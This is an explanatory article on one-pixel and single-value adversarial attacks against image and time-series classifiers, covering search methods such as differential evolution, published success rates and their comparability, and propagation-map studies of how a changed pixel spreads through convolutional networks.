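# Single-pixel and single-value adversarial attacks

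## What it means to change one entry of an input

A single-entry adversarial attack changes one pixel of an image, or one number in a series, to make a trained model give a wrong output. It is the extreme case of using deliberately misleading inputs, a problem older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known cases of such inputs to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. It credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with an effective way to produce them for neural networks.

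Most of the attacks that followed made small changes to the whole input. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel by as much as they liked. Gallagher, Pitropakis and Chrysoulas (2022) applied a similar attack to share prices, looking for the "most impactful entry" in each run of 30 daily values. How often such attacks succeed depends a good deal on what counts as an entry, what counts as success and what the attacker knows about the model, so the definitions come first.

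### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one score for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list of h × w intensities between 0 and 1. A colour image is a list three times as long, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A time series is already an ordered list of real numbers. A model for a long series usually takes a window of consecutive values as one input.

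The raw scores are called logits. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change which class scores highest.

Write f_j(x) for the score of class j, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

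m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

If a network scores a picture of a cat at 5.1 for "cat", 3.1 for "dog" and 0.4 for "ship", the margin is 2, which is the score for "cat" minus the highest other score. The network misclassifies the picture when the margin falls below zero. The margin is more useful to an attacker than the label because the attacker can also use it to tell when a failed change nearly worked, such as one that lowers the margin from 2 to 0.3 without changing the label.

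The gradient of the margin is a list of n rates, one for each number in the input. Each rate tells how much the margin changes per unit change in that number, for very small changes. If the third rate is −4, raising the third number by 0.001 lowers the margin by about 0.004. Networks learn by backpropagation, which computes similar rates for the model's parameters and can also compute them for the input with little extra computation.

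An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker makes to an input x in order to make the model's output wrong. The altered input x + δ must still be valid (no pixel can be darker than black, for example), and δ must stay within some budget. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "threat model" for the combination of the changes the attacker may make and the attacker's goal and knowledge.

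An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. With ten classes, any of nine outputs counts as success for an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks weak enough to leave out of their study. For targeted attacks, they reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target, so a success rate given without the attack's goal deserves caution. With only two classes, such as "buy" and "sell" in the share-price model, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong class.

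Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute gradients; NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and each run of the model is called a query. NIST further divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can calculate the margin and see whether a change helped, but if it returns only the label, the attacker sees no effect until the attack succeeds. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as mainly a way to test a system against the worst case.

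### The single-entry problem

With these terms the problem takes one line. Among all positions i and all allowed values v, find the pair that makes

m(x with entry i set to v)

as small as possible. If that minimum is below zero, a successful untargeted single-entry attack on x exists. If it is above zero, none does, however clever the attacker. A targeted version replaces the margin with the score of the desired class: Su and colleagues maximise the probability of a target class while allowing at most one pixel to differ. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, still state the problem in essentially this form, with a position, a new value between a minimum and a maximum, and a loss to optimise.

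Su and colleagues also describe the attack geometrically. An image of three grey pixels can be represented as a point in three-dimensional space. Changing one pixel moves the point along one of three perpendicular lines through it, as far as the range of legal values permits. An image of n grey pixels has n such lines, which contain a very small fraction of all possible images. For small greyscale images, a computer can test every point on these lines. A 32 × 32 image with 256 brightness levels allows 261,120 single-pixel changes.

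Each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, but researchers normally count it as one entry. The attacker may therefore change red, green and blue together, which allows about 17 billion possible changes to a 32 × 32 image. Carlini and Wagner adopted this rule because they saw no meaningful sense in which an attacker could change one colour channel but not the others. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) justifies the rule by human perception, since changing any channel makes the whole pixel look different.

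Some attacks count every colour value separately, so their results can't be compared directly with those of attacks that count pixels. Croce and colleagues tested their attack both ways on a VGG image classifier. It left 98.2% of photographs misclassified when it could change up to 50 pixels, and 92.8% when it could change up to 50 colour values. Below, an entry means a pixel in an image or one number in a series.

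The phrase "most influential point" has a different meaning in statistics. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced a measure, now known as Cook's distance, of how much each data point contributes to the coefficients of a fitted regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied a related technique to neural networks, estimating how a prediction would change if the model had been trained without a given example. In both cases, the point is a whole training example, and removing it changes the fitted model. In a single-entry attack, the model stays fixed, and the most influential point is the entry in a given input whose change does the most damage.

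### A few large changes or many small ones

An L0 budget, written k, limits how many entries an attacker can change. The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of entries in which they differ, so a single-entry attack has k = 1. The change can be any size, provided the new value is legal. An L-infinity budget, by contrast, allows the attacker to change every entry, each by at most a fixed amount ε (epsilon).

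Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white requires an L0 budget of 1 and an L-infinity budget of 1.0, the full range of pixel values. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, requires an L-infinity budget of about 0.004 and an L0 budget equal to the number of pixels. A model can therefore withstand one kind of attack and fail against the other. Perturbations that change few entries are called sparse, and those that change most or all entries are called dense. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that sparse perturbations are often visible, but a person would still recognise a cat in an image with one altered pixel.

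The two budgets also call for different search methods. If one image differs from the original only at pixel A and another differs only at pixel B, the image halfway between them differs at both, which exceeds a budget of one. The set of permitted inputs is therefore non-convex, and methods that take small gradient steps work poorly on such sets. An L-infinity budget gives a convex set, since any blend of two permitted images is also permitted.

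The standard dense attack exploits this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which computes the perturbation η (eta) in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, θ denotes the model's parameters, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if raising that input number would increase the loss, or −1 if lowering it would. Each input number then moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. In 2014, an attack with ε = 0.25 gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%.

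FGSM is fast but imprecise. Projected gradient descent, one of the later attacks that NIST lists, repeats the step many times at a smaller size and brings the result back within the perturbation budget after each one. The FGSM formula also works unchanged on time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied it to every time step of the series in 85 datasets and cut a network's accuracy by 43.2% on average.

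### A worked example with four entries

The difference between the budgets is easy to calculate for a linear model. Suppose an input has four entries, and the margin is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, with weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0.2). The gradient of the margin then equals these weights at every input. Suppose also that the margin at the current input is 2.

A dense attacker lowers the first, third and fourth entries by ε and raises the second by ε. The margin falls by 3ε + 1ε + 0.5ε + 0.2ε, or 4.7ε in all. It reaches zero when ε = 2/4.7, about 0.43, and the slightest further movement makes the model err. An attacker who may touch only one entry has these options:

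| Entry | Weight | Direction | Distance that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | down | 0.67 |
| Second | −1 | up | 2 |
| Third | 0.5 | down | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | down | 10 |

The first entry is clearly the best one to change, and moving it by 0.67 has the same effect as moving all four by 0.43 each. The single-entry attack also has a smaller total distance, 0.67 against 1.70, because it doesn't change entries that have little effect.

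The range of legal values can still make a one-entry attack fail. If entries must lie between 0 and 1 and the first one is 0.5, it can fall by only 0.5. That lowers the margin by 1.5, which leaves the model correct, and changing any one of the other three entries alone doesn't cause an error either. So the best entry to change is the one with the largest product of weight and possible change, which may not be the one with the largest weight.

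In any linear model, the change needed in a single entry, divided by the ε of the dense attack, equals the sum of the absolute weights divided by the largest absolute weight. In the example, this ratio is 4.7/3, or about 1.6. It is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest, and it is largest when all n weights have the same absolute value w. In that case the dense attack needs ε = m/(nw), while the single-entry attack needs a change of m/w, which is n times as large.

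Changing one pixel of an image may be unable to match the effect of a small change to every pixel. With 1,024 equally weighted grey pixels, shifting every pixel by 1/255 of its range has the same effect as moving one pixel by about four times its whole range. A window of 30 values is far more vulnerable, because the single-value change needed to match a shift of every value is at most 30 times as large as that shift.

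Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. If the weights have average size a, a dense change of ε across n entries moves the output by ε × a × n, so with enough entries, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. FGSM is exact for a linear model. In their test, the error rate of a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found some evidence of the same effect in time series. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool, and a dataset with only 24 values per series was the second hardest of the 85 to attack.

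The argument so far doesn't explain why changing one pixel out of a thousand would ever be enough. A dense attack can add up the effects of changes to many entries, which a single-entry attack cannot do. On the linear account, changing one entry is enough only if the margin is already small or the model depends unusually strongly on that entry.

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient's prediction may be inaccurate when a pixel changes across its full range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that the true change in the margin differs from this prediction by at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how sharply the gradient can vary within that pixel's range. For a colour pixel (C = 3) with a predicted drop of 2 in the margin, the bound guarantees some drop only if λ is below about 1.3.

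The paper also measures how accurate the predictions are partway through searches for damaging pixels. On nine models for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, the correlation between predicted and true changes from adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On models for the larger photographs of ImageNet, it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which is no better than guessing. The sign of the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower a colour value, was more reliable than its size. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to choose which changes to try, but must run the model to learn their effect.

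## How the one-pixel attack searches an image

An attacker can't run a network on all 17 billion or so single-pixel changes to a 32 × 32 colour image, so they must choose which to try. The simplest way is to choose at random. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) did this in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, before anyone had built a dedicated one-pixel attack.

### Random trials on single pixels

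Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The attack picks a pixel at random, gives it an extreme colour and runs the network to see whether the label is now wrong. If it is, the pixel is "critical". The attack uses only the label the network returns, so it works even on a model that returns no scores. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan drew 1,000 test images from each dataset and made half as many trials per image as the image had pixels. They counted only images the network had originally classified correctly.

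The images were normalised, so ordinary colour values lie on either side of zero, usually within a few units of it. The attack keeps the sign of each of the pixel's three values and changes its magnitude to p. With p = 1, a pixel of (0.3, −0.8, 1.2) becomes (1, −1, 1). Changes of that size sometimes made a network mistake an automobile for a truck, or a cat for a dog. With p = 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs were critical.

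The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds because, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledged, no image file can hold a pixel with a normalised value of 100. Their trials are more useful as evidence about which images are vulnerable. Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most pixels belong to the background, and in STL-10, whose photographs have nine times as many pixels as those of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet photographs, which are larger still, the researchers changed 50 random pixels at a time, about 0.1% of the image.

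They then built a second attack that keeps every colour value within the legal range but changes more pixels. It starts with a random tenth of the pixels, changes each one in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. It permanently changes the five pixels that lower this probability most, then looks for the next five among their neighbours, for up to 150 rounds. The permanent change multiplies each colour value by 1.5, and any result outside the legal range wraps round to the other end. If the range runs from −2 to 2, a value of 1.5 becomes 2.25, which wraps round to −1.75, so a very bright pixel can turn very dark.

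This local search raised one network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 11.65% to 97.63%. When it succeeded, it changed an average of about 38 of an image's 1,024 pixels. It was still unknown how often changing one pixel to a legal value would be enough.

### Differential evolution, step by step

Su and colleagues took up that question in 2017 and published a journal version covering more networks in 2019. They considered the earlier one-pixel trials almost equivalent to a random search. Their own attack uses differential evolution, an optimisation algorithm that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997, to choose new tries based on the results of earlier ones. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines them to make new ones and retains those that score better. It needs no gradients, so it suits a black-box attacker who can see the model's scores.

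Each candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), which give the position of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. The positions are uniform over the image, and the colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the range from 0 to 255.
2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the image and run the network on the result. In a targeted attack, the candidate's fitness is the probability of the target class.
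3. Produce 400 children, one for each parent, with the mutation formula below.
4. Run the network on each child and compare its fitness with that of the parent with the same number. The better of the two keeps the place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target class is probable enough or the generations run out. The 2017 version stopped at a probability of 99% or after 75 generations, and the later version allowed 100 generations.

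The mutation formula for a child is:

child = x_r1 + F · (x_r2 − x_r3), with F = 0.5

Here x_r1, x_r2 and x_r3 are three different candidates, which the algorithm picks at random from the current population. Suppose that they are:

- x_r1 = (10, 20, 200, 40, 60)
- x_r2 = (16, 12, 250, 100, 30)
- x_r3 = (12, 18, 150, 20, 90)

Half the difference between the second and the third is (2, −3, 50, 40, −30). Adding it to the first gives (12, 17, 250, 80, 30), an orange-red pixel in column 12, row 17. Suppose the target class is "dog" and the parent with the same number as this child is a green pixel elsewhere in the image. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 12% with the green pixel and 31% with the orange-red one, the child replaces the parent. If the child had reached only 10%, the parent would have stayed.

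The preprint by Su and colleagues has a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Storn and Price's algorithm takes the difference, which is why they called it "differential", and a sum would not work. In the example, a sum would give (24, 35, 400, 100, 120), but the image has no row 35 and red cannot exceed 255. More generally, with a plus sign and F = 0.5, the average child would be twice the average candidate, so colour values centred on 128 would produce children centred on 256.

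The difference between candidates also sets the step size. In the first generation the candidates lie all over the image, so the differences are large and the children land far apart. Once many of the survivors sit near the same damaging pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments to position and colour. Since a child can replace only its own parent, one strong candidate can't replace the whole population at once, and the search keeps some weaker candidates in other parts of the image. Su and colleagues plotted the progress of successful attacks and found that the fitness sometimes changed smoothly and sometimes jumped between generations.

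A search of 100 generations with 400 children in each makes about 40,000 queries, or one for every 430,000 possible one-pixel changes to a 32 × 32 colour image. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that an image is safe from one-pixel attacks, and the success rates below are lower bounds. Su and colleagues expected more generations or a larger population to raise these rates.

### Results on the Kaggle images

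The best-known results come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set distributed by the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks designed in 2013 and 2014. For each image they ran nine targeted searches, one for each wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of the nine worked. The table gives the untargeted success rates, along with those of a random search and of a later experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

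| Images and search method | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test images, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

People quote several other numbers for the same attack. The first row averages 68.4%, while the abstract of another version of *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* gives 67.97%. The first version reported 73.8% on a single network.

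For targeted attacks on the Kaggle images, the success rates were only 19.82%, 23.15% and 17.09%. On average, an attacker could push an image into about two of the nine wrong classes. Some target classes were much easier to reach than others. The attack could easily get a cat classified as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. It could push one picture of a dog into any of the nine other classes, depending on which pixel it changed and how.

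A successful attack on these three networks took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average, or 31 to 50 generations. This is a lot for an attacker who pays for each query or has a limited number of them, and trying several target classes multiplies the number of queries. The attack also changed the pixel's colour channels by an average of 123 to 145 units out of 255, about half their range.

The random search shows how much of the success is due to differential evolution. On VGG16, differential evolution succeeded four times as often as random changes, but on the all-convolutional network only 1.4 times as often. It is hard to tell how fair the comparison was, because Su and colleagues give two different budgets for the random search. They say it made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If the budgets were equal, the gain comes from the better search.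 If the random search had only 100 attempts, some of the gain comes from making far more queries. In that case, the more remarkable result is that 100 random changes were enough to fool one network on half the images.

The same algorithm can change several pixels if each candidate holds five numbers for each pixel. With three pixels, untargeted success on the all-convolutional network rose from 68.71% to 86.53%. With five pixels, success on Network in Network rose from 72.85% to 86.34%. Targeted success roughly doubled in both cases. The caption of the results table assigns the two runs to different networks, so their similar success rates don't show how much the fourth and fifth pixels helped. The 2017 version used one network throughout, and success rose from 73.8% with one pixel to 82.0% with three and 87.3% with five.

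### Why the original test set gave lower success rates

On the original CIFAR-10 test images, the attack succeeded about a third to a half as often as on the Kaggle images. Unlike the original images, the Kaggle images carry added noise, which makes a network less accurate and less confident. Su and colleagues also attacked Kaggle images that the network had already misclassified, and treated the network's prediction as the true label. If the network had classified a ship as an airplane, any change to that classification counted as a success, even a correction to "ship". On the original test set, they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly.

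A rough calculation shows that including the misclassified images explains only a small part of the gap. The all-convolutional network had an accuracy of 86.94%, so about 13 in every 100 attacked images may have been misclassified beforehand. The attack succeeded on about 69 in 100. Even if those 69 included all 13 misclassified images, the attack also succeeded on 56 of the other 87 (64%). The same calculation gives at least 69% for Network in Network and at least 57% for VGG16. These figures would be lower if the networks misclassified more of the noisy images than their reported accuracies suggest, but the error rate would have to be very high to bring them down to between 22% and 36%.

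Noise is the more likely explanation. A network that is unsure about a noisy picture has a small margin, and changing one pixel may be enough to erase it. The margin is usually larger on the clean images. Even when an attack on them succeeded, the wrong class the network chose had an average probability of only 54% to 60%, compared with 65% to 79% on the Kaggle images.

The search may account for some of the difference. To save time on the original test set, Su and colleagues cut the population to 300 and the limit to 50 generations, at least for the targeted attacks, which allows 15,000 queries. They justified this by saying that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded early, but the averages they reported for two of the three networks were 16,000 and 20,000 queries. They also made small changes to two of the networks. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to say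 exactly how much of the drop is due to noise.

Of the three networks, VGG16 was the hardest to fool on the Kaggle images, but the all-convolutional network was the hardest on the original images.

Su and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that changing a single pixel can make a network misclassify roughly a quarter to a third of clean CIFAR-10 images. In a table caption, they concluded that it could do so for "most of the natural images", but the table lists success rates of 35.20% and 31.40%, which contradict that conclusion. The conclusion does hold for the noisy Kaggle images with the networks they tested.

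The same table compares the one-pixel attack with the local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, and lists a 97.89% success rate for the local search on Network in Network. That figure is the network's total error rate after the attack, which includes the 16.54% of images it already misclassified. Excluding those images lowers the success rate only to about 97.5%. The local search changed 33 pixels on average and fooled the network almost three times as often as the one-pixel attack.

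### One pixel in a larger photograph

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. They resized the photographs to 227 × 227 pixels, about 50 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, but kept the same limit on queries. With 1,000 classes, searching separately for each wrong class would have been very slow, so they ran a single search to lower the probability of the correct class.

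The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the images, after 25,600 queries on average. The sample had only 150 images, so about 24 attacks succeeded, and sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 10% to 22% for the success rate. The rate is also hard to interpret because AlexNet classified only 57.26% of test images correctly, and the sample probably included many photographs that it had already got wrong, since Su and colleagues followed the same procedure as on CIFAR-10. After a successful attack, the winning class had an average probability of 22.91%, so the network's confidence in its answer was usually low.

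This is still evidence that changing one pixel in more than 50,000 can sometimes change the output. Su and colleagues argued from results like these that Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples, in which many small changes add up, "might not be necessary". Their attacks show that a model can fail without that accumulation. But they succeeded much more often on noisy images than on clean ones, which suggests that many of the affected images were already close to a decision boundary. Propagation maps, which trace a changed pixel through a network's layers, show more directly what happens inside the network.

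### Later search methods

Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published between 2017 and 2026 and found that differential evolution is still the most common search method. They take this as a sign of wide adoption, not of superiority. Most of the alternatives are meant to reduce the number of queries.

Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population, but it moves each candidate towards the best position that candidate has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. Morshed and colleagues describe an attack on facial-expression classifiers that confines the swarm to superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). It halved the computing time and reached success rates of 26% to 77%, depending on the dataset, but it failed outside the regions that mattered most to the classifier.

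CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. After each round, it shifts and stretches the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. Su and colleagues had suggested it as a possible improvement on their search. In the studies that Morshed and colleagues reviewed, it converged quickly on small images and succeeded on 26% to 50% of traffic signs and handwritten digits. Its weakness was that its solutions lacked variety, because it concentrates the search early.

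RISOPA (2024) separates the choice of pixel from the choice of colour. It first pushes each pixel in turn to the opposite end of the colour range, runs the network once for each change and keeps the 30 pixels that most raise the target class's score. It then adjusts the colour of each of these pixels by gradient ascent with momentum, taking small steps in the direction that raises the score and carrying over part of each step into the next. Gradient ascent is a reasonable choice if the score changes fairly smoothly with a pixel's colour. RISOPA plots the score for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds only a few local peaks, so searching with a large population of candidates would help little. The method also avoids using gradients to predict the effect of a large colour change, because such predictions are poor.

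Morshed and colleagues report that RISOPA is up to 57 times as fast as differential evolution but needs partial access to the model. The speed figure compares a version of RISOPA that stops at the first success with a differential evolution search that keeps looking for the most confident wrong answer. When both methods looked for the most confident wrong answer, RISOPA was 4.8 times as fast, with almost the same success rate. Most of the 57-fold gain therefore comes from accepting the first attack that works.

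OPA4HR (2026) addresses high-resolution images, for which differential evolution requires especially heavy computation. It combines momentum with finite differences, which estimate a gradient without access to the model's internals. The attacker changes a colour value slightly, runs the model again and divides the change in the score by the change in the value. Morshed and colleagues report that this roughly halved the number of queries in tests on three larger convolutional networks.

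### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Morshed and colleagues advise against ranking the algorithms by these percentages, because the studies differ in their datasets, networks, goals, search settings and ways of measuring success. The difference between a 77% success rate on faces and a 50% rate on traffic signs may come more from the images than from the algorithms.

Success rates reported under the same dataset name may not be comparable. The review reports that the original attack succeeded on up to 68% of CIFAR-10 images, a figure that matches the results on Kaggle's noisy set. On the clean test images, the original attack succeeded at most about 35% of the time, so a new method that succeeded on 50% of them would wrongly look worse. The review's text also credits an attack called CriPI with 83% success on CIFAR-10, but only the comparison table shows that this attack changed five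 pixels.

Torchattacks, a software library of adversarial attacks, includes a one-pixel attack modelled on Su and colleagues' attack. By default it uses a population of 10 and runs for 10 steps, so it tries roughly a hundred candidates per image, while the original could try 40,000. It also stops at the first misclassification. A researcher who keeps the default settings is testing a much weaker attack under the same name, and could easily conclude that a network is robust only because the short search failed.

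A fair comparison of search methods needs the number of queries as well as the success rate, but Morshed and colleagues found that only a few studies report running time or queries. They judged 28 of the 32 studies reproducible, but only two came with a complete code repository. They call for testing several search methods on the same images and networks, with the same measures of success.

Such tests would also need newer networks, because nearly all the evidence concerns convolutional networks, many of them designed before 2018. None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are harder to fool with one pixel. Morshed and colleagues think that mixing a pixel with the rest of its patch might weaken its effect, but none of the studies they reviewed had tested this.

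## How one changed pixel spreads through a network

The search by Su and colleagues finds damaging pixels but doesn't show why they do damage. A single pixel makes up 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Most of the values in a network's first layer don't depend on that pixel, but nearly all the values in the last layer can.

### From one pixel to the class scores

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values where the image matches the filter's pattern. A layer usually has dozens of filters, each with its own map.

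Suppose a filter covers 3 × 3 pixels of a greyscale image and has a weight of 1 in the centre and −0.125 in the eight positions around it. An attacker brightens one pixel by 0.8. Nine placements of the filter include that pixel, so nine numbers in the feature map change. One rises by 0.8 and the eight around it each fall by 0.1.

If the second layer also has 3 × 3 filters, the change can reach 5 × 5 positions there and 7 × 7 in the third layer. The receptive field of a number in the network, which is the part of the image that can affect that number, grows at the same rate. After 16 such layers, it is 33 pixels wide, wider than a CIFAR-10 image.

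Pooling speeds up the spread by shrinking the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, so a filter in the next layer covers twice the distance in the original image. Max pooling can also stop a change. If a block contains 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the 0.3 to 0.4 has no effect on the output, but raising it to 0.9 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.9. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which removes a change from −0.6 to −0.2. Thresholds like these are one reason the gradient is a poor guide to what a full pixel change will do.

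ResNet, a deep convolutional network, also adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so a change can bypass the filters. At the end, it averages each of the last feature maps and computes every class score as a weighted sum of the averages. In the standard version for CIFAR-10, the last maps are 8 × 8, so a change at one position counts for only 1/64 of an average. The change must spread or grow very large to move the scores much.

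### Propagation maps

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, introduced propagation maps to measure this spread. They ran a network on the clean image and on the altered one, then subtracted the second set of feature maps from the first. For layer i, with n filters numbered by k, they defined a maximum and an average version:

PMmaxᵢ = max over k of (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv)

PMavgᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv)

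FM is a feature map for the clean image, and FM^adv is the same map for the altered image. Suppose three filters produce 0.4, 1.0 and 0.2 at some position for the clean image, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for the altered one. The differences are 0, 0.9 and −0.3, with a maximum of 0.9 and an average of 0.2. The average understates the disturbance because a rise in one filter's output partly cancels a fall in another's. Vargas and Su's abstract refers to absolute differences, which would give an average of 0.4, but their formulas don't take absolute values.

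The attacks on ResNet used the same differential evolution settings as the 2017 attack, and only images that the network had classified correctly were counted. In one attack that changed the network's answer to "automobile", the disturbance began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, with differences close to the largest values in the clean map. The maximum difference rose and fell across the layers, while the average stayed about the same.

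A strong disturbance in the last layer doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, though. Vargas and Su show three pixel changes that failed:

- On a picture of a cat, the disturbance had almost disappeared by the last layer.
- On a picture of a horse, it was at least as strong as in the successful attack. The network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%.
- On a picture of an airplane, it was also strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

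The large disturbance may have affected the airplane more than its small drop in confidence suggests. When only one other class is a serious rival, the margin is roughly ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. By this formula, the horse's margin fell from about 4.6 to 0.1. The airplane's 100% is a rounded figure. If the true probability was 99.999%, a fall to 99% would cut the margin from 11.5 to 4.6, which is more than the horse lost. The airplane may have kept its correct label simply because it started further from the decision boundary.

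Of 1,000 attacks on ResNet, 318 succeeded and 682 failed. The average maps of the two groups look much alike, though successful changes lay closer to the centre of the image and failed ones were more evenly spread. The average size of the disturbance in each layer didn't distinguish the groups.

This is less surprising given that the failed attacks also came from searches for a damaging pixel, so neither group represents ordinary pixels. Propagation maps also show the size of a disturbance but not its direction. If the network gives a feature map the same weight for "cat" and "dog", even a huge change in that feature map moves both scores equally and leaves the margin between them unchanged. Propagation maps are therefore good evidence that one pixel can disturb the whole of a deep network, but they don't explain which disturbances change the network's answer.

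### Moving the pixel

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded on 2,934 with LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and on 1,638 with ResNet. For each success, without searching again, they applied the same colour change to a random pixel of the original image, then to one of the eight pixels adjacent to the original position.

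| Where the colour change goes | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The position found by the search (share of all images) | 59% | 33% |
| A random pixel (share of successful attacks) | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| An adjacent pixel (share of successful attacks) | 33.1% | 31.3% |

On LeNet, an attack moved to a pixel next to the original one was about seven times as likely to succeed as one moved to a random pixel, and on ResNet it was ten times as likely. Vargas and Su concluded from this that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, not pixels or neurons. They reason that neighbouring pixels feed into the same convolutions, so changing either should have much the same effect. They also note that two very different networks had nearly the same success rate on adjacent pixels.

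The test shows that vulnerability is regional, but the conclusion about receptive fields goes too far. Moving the change by one pixel made the attack fail about two times in three, so the paper is wrong to call neighbouring pixels "equally vulnerable". A filter also has a different weight at each of its positions, so two pixels under the same filter can affect its output differently. And the conclusion can only apply to the small receptive fields of the early layers. In the deepest layers of ResNet, the receptive field can cover the whole image, so it would include random pixels too, yet changing random pixels almost never worked.

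Vargas and Su didn't rule out a simpler explanation. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours and belong to the same part of an object, so making the same change to either one could have a similar effect in almost any classifier. This would also explain the similar success rates on the two networks better than receptive fields do, since LeNet's filters are larger than ResNet's but the photographs came from the same dataset. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring how success falls with distance in networks with different filter sizes, and in a network with no convolutions.

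### Why one pixel can be enough

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why changing one pixel can change a network's classification. One is about the size of the margin, and the other two are about how far a single pixel can lower it, so all three could be true at once.

The first is that many images already lie near a decision boundary. Morshed and colleagues give this as the basic geometric reason, and it fits the much higher success rates on the noisy Kaggle images than on clean ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because Vargas and Su's horse started at 99% confidence and one pixel removed nearly all of its margin. The locality test is even better evidence of this. If vulnerable images were so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance would push them across it, the colour change would have worked at random positions too, but it worked at only 3% to 5% of them,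 even though all the images were known to be vulnerable.

The second explanation is low resolution. A pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.002% of a 224 × 224 one, and Morshed and colleagues argue that each pixel in a small image carries more of the meaning. They cite the original attack's lower success rate on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But those experiments also differed in their networks, number of classes and image noise, and the attack was given no extra queries for the larger photographs. *GreedyPixel* (2025), an attack that changes many pixels, was also more effective on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and the paper attributes the gap to the query limit, which allowed the attack to reach only some of the pixels. Large images may therefore seem safer partly because they need a larger search. Attacking the same photographs at several resolutions, with a search that grows with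 the image, would show how large this effect is.

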